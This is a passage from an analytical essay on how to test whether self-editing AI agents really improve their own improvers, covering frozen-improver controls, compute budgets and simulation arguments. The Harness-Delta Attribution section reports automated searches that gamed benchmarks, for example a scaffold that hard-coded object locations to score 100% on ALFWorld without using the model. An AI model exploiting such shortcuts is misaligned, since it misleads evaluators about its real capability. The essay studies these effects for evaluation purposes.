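That is only three more correct answers in 100, so they also compared the two graders on the full benchmark, where ProofAutoGrader scored 0.561 and the evolved grader 0.601. The full benchmark includes the questions that guided the search, so this comparison slightly favors the evolved grader. The evolved grader did better mainly because it more often recognized solutions that deserved partial credit, although it got slightly worse at recognizing fully correct ones.

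The much lower scores on the full benchmark suggest that the 100 test questions were unusually easy for these graders. The lower scores also leave plenty of room for improvement in principle. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* found that, across 14 models, ProofAutoGrader's average grades had a correlation with experts' average grades of 0.96 on basic proof problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averages can agree closely even when many individual grades are wrong, and the paper recommends that people continue to verify individual results.

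The run that started from ProofAutoGrader doesn't show that the transferred improver was needed. The seed improver might also have gained three points from such a good start, since it would no longer have needed to discover the answer format. Freezing both improvers and giving each 50 edits to ProofAutoGrader would be a better transfer test than starting from zero. By the paper's estimates, each run would use roughly 22 million tokens.

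The most useful missing arm for testing whether improvements compound is the evolved improver frozen for all 200 edits. If it also reached about 0.640, the results would not show that the second round of self-editing helped. If it stayed at 0.630 while self-editing runs reached 0.8 on a task with more room, the improvers would clearly have kept getting better. On the present task, the ceiling could hide the difference even with this arm.

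The speed of progress might be more informative than the final scores. The runs from transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, which is what a head start would produce. In one of them, an edit in generation 3 fixed the grader's tendency to solve problems instead of grading them, and later useful changes came in generations 18, 37 and 168. The best grader in that run appears to have needed only about five code edits. When a task requires so few successful edits, an excellent improver has little chance to pull ahead of a good one over 200 iterations.

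Zhang and colleagues claim in their March 2026 abstract that improvements to the improver transfer between domains and "accumulate across runs". The evidence for transfer is good, but it supports accumulation only in the limited sense that an improvement from one run remained useful in another. The final scores don't establish that the second run improved the improver further.

In the introduction to the November version, Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause.

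## What the comparisons can and cannot separate

The table puts the comparisons side by side. A plus sign means that the self-editing arm, or the evolved improver, did better.

| Comparison | Frozen part | Same in both arms | Seed improver | Runs per arm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | mutation-prompts | model, selection, other operators | one-line instructions | 1 reported | usually positive, size mostly unreported |
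| MetaSkill-Evolve | five instruction files | model, the agents' roles and order | short role descriptions | 1 reported | +6.4, +8.1 and +1.9 points |
| STOP | no frozen arm | | one batch of attempts | 5 self-editing | no estimate |
| Gödel Agent | a different system's designer | benchmarks, GPT-3.5 as solver | four tools and a detailed prompt | 6, against an unstated number | +10.8 points on maths, at most +1.5 elsewhere |
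| Darwin Gödel Machine | agent that implements the edits | models, o1's diagnosis, parent choice | shell and whole-file editor | 1 (3 self-editing on Polyglot) | +11 and +10 points |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | no frozen arm | | the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed | 1 reported, self-editing | no estimate |
| Hyperagents, full search | whole improver | models, scoring, parent choice | one-line prompt without a goal | 5 | +0.71 and +0.16 |
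| Hyperagents, transfer | both the seed and the evolved improver | starting agent, outer loop, number of edits | as above | 5 | +0.62 |

Ranking these results by size would be misleading. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 11 points come from agents that carried out o1's suggestions, and the hyperagents' 0.71 comes from a task on which the seed rarely found the right answer format. Only the transfer test measures the improver itself. The other results are final scores of target agents, which are weak evidence of how the improver changed.

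### A single jump can look like steady growth

A small model shows why. Suppose each edit closes a fraction `r` of the gap between the current score and a ceiling. A better improver has a higher `r`. After 80 edits, the run has covered this share of the distance from the seed's score to the ceiling:

`1 − (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_80)`

Consider three runs:

- In the frozen run, `r` stays at 0.02.
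- In the one-off run, `r` is 0.02 for the first 10 edits and 0.05 for the other 70.
- In the compounding run, `r` starts at 0.02 and grows by 3% with every edit, reaching about 0.21 by the last one.

| Share of the distance covered | 20 edits | 40 edits | 60 edits | 80 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| One-off | 51% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Compounding | 42% | 79% | 97% | 99.9% |

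If the seed solves 20% of the benchmark and the ceiling is 50%, the final scores are 44.0% with a frozen improver, 49.3% with a one-off improvement to the improver, and 50.0% with compounding improvements. A frozen-improver control would correctly show that changing the improver helped, by 5 or 6 points. But the one-off and compounding runs differ by only 0.7 points, little more than one task in 200.

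The full learning curves also do little to separate one-off from compounding improvement. The two scores never differ by more than 3 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score on 200 tasks. A single jump to 0.09 instead of 0.05 would reproduce the compounding run's final score of 99.9%.

Much of this trouble arises because both runs end up near the ceiling. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge page, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluation gets harder as the agent gets better. This leaves more room for improvement. But early and late scores then come from different tests, so researchers would still need a common test to compare the improvers.

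The model also assumes that the remaining failures stay equally easy to fix. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research as a whole, drops this assumption. It separates the gain that better AI feeds back into research from "frontier hardness", the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability advances. In the small model, if the improver becomes twice as good while the remaining failures become half as easy to fix, `r` doesn't change. The curve can therefore be flat even though the improver is still getting better.

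### Testing improvers from several points in a run

To tell one-off gains from compounding ones, researchers need to measure improvers from different points in the same run. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets much the same standard for recursive improvement as *Who Improves the Robot?*, but it also counts a successor that achieves a comparable improvement with less work.

1. Run the self-editing search several times and save an improver after 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 edits. An archive contains many improvers at each point, so draw one using the outer loop's own weights for choosing parents. Picking the most promising improver would overstate how good the typical editor was.
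2. Freeze each saved improver and give them all the same starting target agents, on tasks that the search never used. The starting agents should already produce valid answers.
3. Give every improver the same compute budget and measure imp@k, using separate questions to choose the best new agent and to score it.
4. Repeat the tests, and compare improvers from the same search with each other.

In the small model, the results are easy to tell apart. The table shows the share of the gap that each saved improver closes in 20 edits when they all start from the same agent.

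| Improver saved after | 0 edits | 20 edits | 40 edits | 60 edits | 80 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off run | 33% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Compounding run | 33% | 52% | 74% | 92% | 99% |

With 50 edits instead of 20, the one-off run's better improver would close 92% of the gap and the compounding run's improver from edit 40 would close 97%, so the ceiling would again hide most of the difference between them. A short test or a much harder task shows the difference more clearly.

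Noise would probably be the main obstacle. The hyperagents' self-editing runs on maths grading suggested a standard deviation of about 0.07 between runs. If imp@k varied as much, each improver would need about eight tests for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between two improvers, and about 31 tests for a difference of 0.05. Testing five improvers eight times each, at roughly 22 million tokens per test, would use nearly 900 million tokens. The searches also need repeating, because testing one improver many times doesn't show what another search would have produced.

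*Skill^∞* (2026), which evolves instructions for improving an agent's skills, scores an improver in a way that would suit this design. It averages the improver's gains over several optimization problems, each with its own starting skill, tasks and search budget. This reduces the risk that an improver looks good only because it suits one starting agent.

#### Did better improvers cause the later gains?

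A rise in imp@k from one saved improver to the next would rule out a single jump, but it wouldn't show that improvers were getting better at making improvers. In the compounding run, `r` grows by 3% per edit. A fixed outside editor that made each improver 3% better would produce the same curve.

*Skill^∞* describes improvements to its improver as "self-reinforcing", since each one strengthens the procedure that produces the next. Testing this requires a further comparison, in which the improvers saved after 20 and 60 edits each edit a copy of the same third improver with the same budget, and researchers measure the imp@k of the resulting improvers. If the later improver reliably produced better ones, skill at making improvers would have grown too.

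Adding an arm in which the original seed edits every new improver would complete the test. STOP lacks such an arm too. If imp@k rose just as fast in that arm, the improvers would be accumulating useful code without becoming better at editing one another. *Who Improves the Robot?* also requires that a changed procedure govern later improvement attempts, so an improver that is stored in the archive but never used as an editor shouldn't count as a step in a recursive chain.

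#### A good improver written by people

The test also needs a strong fixed improver, because almost any change to a weak one looks like progress. Programmers could write an improver that states the goal, reads recent results, edits single passages of code and checks that the new agent runs.

The researchers should limit the programmers' effort in advance, for example to two working days without access to the test tasks, so that the programmers can't keep tuning their improver until it wins. If the evolved improvers' imp@k rose to about the level of the human-written one and then stopped, self-editing would have saved people some work. If it passed that level and kept rising, a weak seed would no longer explain the result.

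### Equal iterations are not equal compute

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagent experiments, both arms ran for the same number of iterations, but an evolved improver may use more compute per edit than the seed. This difference alone could produce the apparent benefit of self-editing. Suppose the better improver in the one-off run uses three times as many tokens per edit as the seed. With roughly the same total number of tokens, the frozen seed could make about 240 edits instead of 80. It would then cover 99% of the distance to the ceiling, slightly more than the one-off run.

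A fairer experiment would give each arm a fixed amount of money or tokens and plot its best score against its spending so far. That spending should include scoring, which made up part of the extra cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's full run.

Running the frozen-improver control for longer would also test a claim in the MetaSkill-Evolve paper. Wang and colleagues suggest that search with a fixed improver stalls when it keeps producing failures that its diagnostic method can't handle. If so, a frozen improver has a lower limit on performance, and extra edits won't help. If the control's performance keeps rising slowly, the frozen improver is only less efficient.

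It is harder to decide how to count the compute used to find the better improver. If a search uses 100 million tokens to find an improver that saves 10 million on each later project, it takes ten projects to recover them. Someone with a single project should count the whole search, but it can be almost ignored if the improver will be reused hundreds of times.

#### Extra attempts by the finished agent

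The target agent can also use more compute when it answers questions. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run writes up to three patches per problem and chooses one. If the control's best agent writes only one patch, it should also get three attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much such differences matter when an automatic search edits a scaffold, which they call a harness. They compare four versions of an agent:

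- `H_0`, the starting scaffold
- `H_scale`, the starting scaffold with as much compute per task as the evolved one uses
- `H_evolved`, the scaffold that the search found
- `H_neutral`, the evolved scaffold with any detected benchmark shortcuts disabled

If `S` is a version's score on the tasks used in the search, the total gain splits into three parts:

`S(H_evolved) − S(H_0) = [S(H_scale) − S(H_0)] + [S(H_evolved) − S(H_neutral)] + [S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale)]`

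The brackets give the gain from extra compute, the gain from shortcuts and the remaining gain. If the scores, in the order of the list, were 40, 50, 70 and 62, the total gain of 30 points would split into 10 from extra compute, 8 from shortcuts and 12 remaining.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. In one extreme case, the search expanded a small model's scaffold from 66 to 503 lines, and the new scaffold scored 100% on ALFWorld's household tasks. It contained hard-coded rules for where objects usually are and never called the language model.

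The split depends on judgement, because an AI agent looks for shortcuts and a human reviewer checks its proposals. For example, knowing that tomatoes are often on countertops could count as a benchmark trick or as common sense. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily a lasting improvement. With two Qwen models on SWE-bench, the method assigned the entire gain to this remainder, yet the evolved scaffolds did worse than the originals on new tasks. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the remainder as an upper limit on general improvement.

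In most of these settings, a separate Claude Opus 4.8 agent proposed the edits, so both large gains and shortcuts can appear without self-reference. To estimate what self-editing adds, researchers could remove the gains due to shortcuts from both arms and compare the remaining gains, though they would still need held-out tests.

#### When repeated attempts beat a search

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether searching for a better scaffold is worth the compute at all. They are a different group from those behind MetaSkill-Evolve and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowed every method five rounds or attempts per task. The table gives the average score across three models.

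| Method | No access to the tests | Tests available, one attempt counted | Tests available, any of five attempts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Original scaffold, five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Search for a better shared scaffold | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |

The 12-point gap in the middle column exaggerates the disadvantage of searching, because the 82.0% comes from using the tests to pick a correct answer out of five, while the 69.7% comes from a single attempt. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with a gap of 3 points.

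Five rounds is also a very short search, so this is weak evidence about runs with 80 or 100 edits. The search method did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, where revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% at the same budget. Searching may therefore help when tasks are long and the agent has a lot to learn about each one.

Neither group of critics reran the frozen-improver controls. Their experiments mostly measure how much a search adds to the original agent, while the controls measure how much changing the improver adds to a search. No independent replication of the frozen arms for the Darwin Gödel Machine or the hyperagents seems to have appeared by October 2026.

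Some researchers have become more careful about what they call self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical or simulated environments, calls a gain self-improvement only when it is measured against a control line of agents.

### Notes that change how a frozen improver works

So far, freezing an improver has meant keeping its code and prompts unchanged. This becomes ambiguous when the improver reads notes left by earlier agents.

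In one hyperagent run, for example, an edit made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and the improver then wrote a note describing the next version. The new prompt would give clear reasons for rejecting a paper, set explicit thresholds and reject borderline papers by default, with a target accuracy of 62 to 64%. This note is mostly about the task, so a frozen improver that read it would have better information about reviewing papers.

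A notes file might contain an instruction about how to edit, such as "Before every edit, group the last 50 failures by cause and fix the most common one." A language model may follow this instruction just as it would if it were in its main prompt. The improver would then work differently even though nobody had changed its code.

What the text does matters more here than its file type. In MetaSkill-Evolve, the improver's editable parts are all Markdown files, so a rule that only program code counts would leave nothing to freeze. Researchers could test what the notes do by giving them to an improver working on an unrelated task. If that task were editing a robot controller, advice about grouping failures might help, but advice about borderline papers should be of little use.

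They could also test code and notes separately, by starting every run from the same target agent with one of four improvers:

| | Empty notes | Notes from the earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| Seed code | original improver | effect of the notes alone |
| Evolved code | effect of the code alone | complete evolved improver |

If the seed with the notes did as well as the complete evolved improver, the useful lessons would be in the notes. If the evolved code did as well without the notes, the lessons would be in the code. If only the combination worked, as it might when the evolved code contains the tool for searching the notes, it would make little sense to separate the contributions of the code and the notes.

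For a long search, I think it's best to report two controls. One would freeze the code but let the notes accumulate, and the other would freeze both. Comparing the full system with the first control would measure the value of changing the code, and comparing the two controls would measure the value of accumulating notes.

Freezing the improver is harder in systems that also train their model. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, in which the model being trained also proposes and schedules the changes. Keeping the improver's instructions fixed wouldn't freeze it, because each round of training changes the model that follows them. A proper control would have to use a copy of the model with its original weights to make every edit.

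### A fixed program can simulate a self-editing one

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a detailed theoretical reason to doubt that self-editing can achieve anything a fixed program can't.

Consider everything that can change in a self-editing system: the target agent, the scaffold, the memory, the stored data, the evaluator and the improver. Call all of this the state, `s_t`. The next state is then

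`s_{t+1} = T(s_t)`

where `T` means "run the improver in the current state and save the result". The improver may be different at every step, but `T` is always the same. A fixed program that keeps applying `T` therefore reproduces the entire self-editing run, however often the improver rewrites itself.

Whenever a self-improving system runs on a computer, some part of the process stays fixed. Gödel Agent, for example, can replace its own decision function, but the Python interpreter that runs the old and new versions stays the same.

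Lu proves that if a self-editing system always gives the right answer to some class of yes-or-no questions, a fixed program with the same resources can too. This holds even when the system decides how many revisions to make. The proof covers exact, deterministic procedures, which include a language model with fixed decoding and a time limit.

#### What the argument leaves open

The phrase "the same resources" is essential because the unconstrained Gödel Agent raised its scores mainly by calling stronger models, and a fixed program without access to those models is not guaranteed to match it. Lu distinguishes changing an agent's code from changing what it has access to. Better access can give an agent new abilities even if its code stays the same.

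The fixed program in the proof also differs from the improver in a frozen-improver control because it runs each new improver, whereas the control stores the new improvers' code but lets only the seed edit. The theorem guarantees that some fixed program can match the self-editing system, but not that the seed can. A seed that never looks at its test results may stay stuck for a very long time.

The distinction is less clear when the improver is a language model. When the frozen hyperagent improver edits a child, it can read the child's improver code and follow the instructions in it, which would at least roughly simulate the child's improver. Its prompt doesn't ask for this, and nothing suggests that it happened often, but a more capable model might do it unprompted.

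Finally, the proof puts no limit on running time. Lu gives the example of an agent that can keep adding answers to a table. It answers the stored questions faster, but a slower program could have worked out every answer from the start. The added speed is still a practical improvement, because an agent that finds a good edit in an hour is more useful than one that needs a century.

So under this theory, the question is how much less compute a self-editing system needs to reach a given score. Lu notes that the proof sets no limit on practical gains. Only experiments with matched budgets can measure them.

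#### A small experiment on speed

Lu also ran an experiment without language models, in which a learner identifies a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. The rule has 12 unknown bits, and every method needs exactly 12 answers to find it. The methods differ in which questions the learner asks first, and so in how soon it can answer the most common inputs.

The common inputs changed halfway through each run, and the table gives results from after the change. "Certain early" is the average share of inputs whose answers the learner could be sure of before asking all 12 questions.

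| Method | Certain early | Sample inspections per round |
|---|---|---|
| Question list learned earlier, then frozen | 9.4% | not given |
| Question list revised in every round | 49.7% | 49,920 |
| Fixed rule that chooses questions from the current sample | 53.2% | 768 |

Revision looks much better than the frozen list, but it does slightly worse than the fixed rule and needs 65 times as many sample inspections. The fixed rule does well because it reads new data, so it can adapt without anyone changing its code.

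The experiment is a toy, and even in the revised version the procedure for making revisions stays fixed. We therefore can't infer from it whether self-editing language-model agents would beat a good fixed improver. But it shows how much the result of such a comparison can depend on which fixed procedure is the control.

### Meta^n applies one fixed operation to its own output

Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang built Meta^n (2026), a system that comes close to putting the simulation argument into practice. Its improver, `Ω`, never changes. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), `Ω` reads the code of the existing layers and the records of how they performed, and then writes another layer:

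`layer_{n+1} = Ω(code and records of layers 1 to n)`

Each new layer contains a strategy for the task and a library of functions that the system can call. In an invented example, the first layer might write programs to solve grid puzzles. After reading how those programs failed, `Ω` might add a second layer with a function for rotating grids, and then a third that decides which puzzles need that function. This continues until more layers no longer raise the validation score.

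Meta^n beat earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks in the paper, with two language models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are hard to solve by memorization, it was the only method to score above zero; Gödel Agent was among those that scored zero. The layers also took on different roles, such as choosing a strategy or routing tasks, without being prompted to. In ablations, most of the benefit of recursion came from the information that each layer passed to the next.

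These results support the idea that cumulative progress doesn't require an editable improver, as Meta Agent Search already suggested. They don't show that a fixed improver is better, because Meta^n and Gödel Agent differ in many ways besides self-editing. A direct test would run Meta^n twice and let the system rewrite `Ω` in only one run.

`Ω` is also only arguably fixed. Its text stays the same, but it reads strategies that earlier layers wrote, and these may affect how it designs the next layer. They could therefore have the same effect as the procedural notes discussed above. A control that froze only `Ω` would miss that kind of change.

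The amount `Ω` can read is also limited. *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation* (2026), which builds on Meta^n, explains that the system cuts the available history to a fixed size before each call, although Envisioning describes `Ω`'s input as growing with every layer. A fixed program can simulate a better improver only if the instructions it needs remain after this cut.

Editable code may have a practical advantage over notes. An improver can turn a lesson into a Python function that runs every time without taking up space in the model's prompt, while a note helps only when the model reads it. Researchers could test this by giving a self-editing improver and a fixed improver with notes more and more prompt space for history, under the same total budget. If the gap between them closed as the space increased, much of the benefit of self-editing would have come from storing lessons more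 efficiently.
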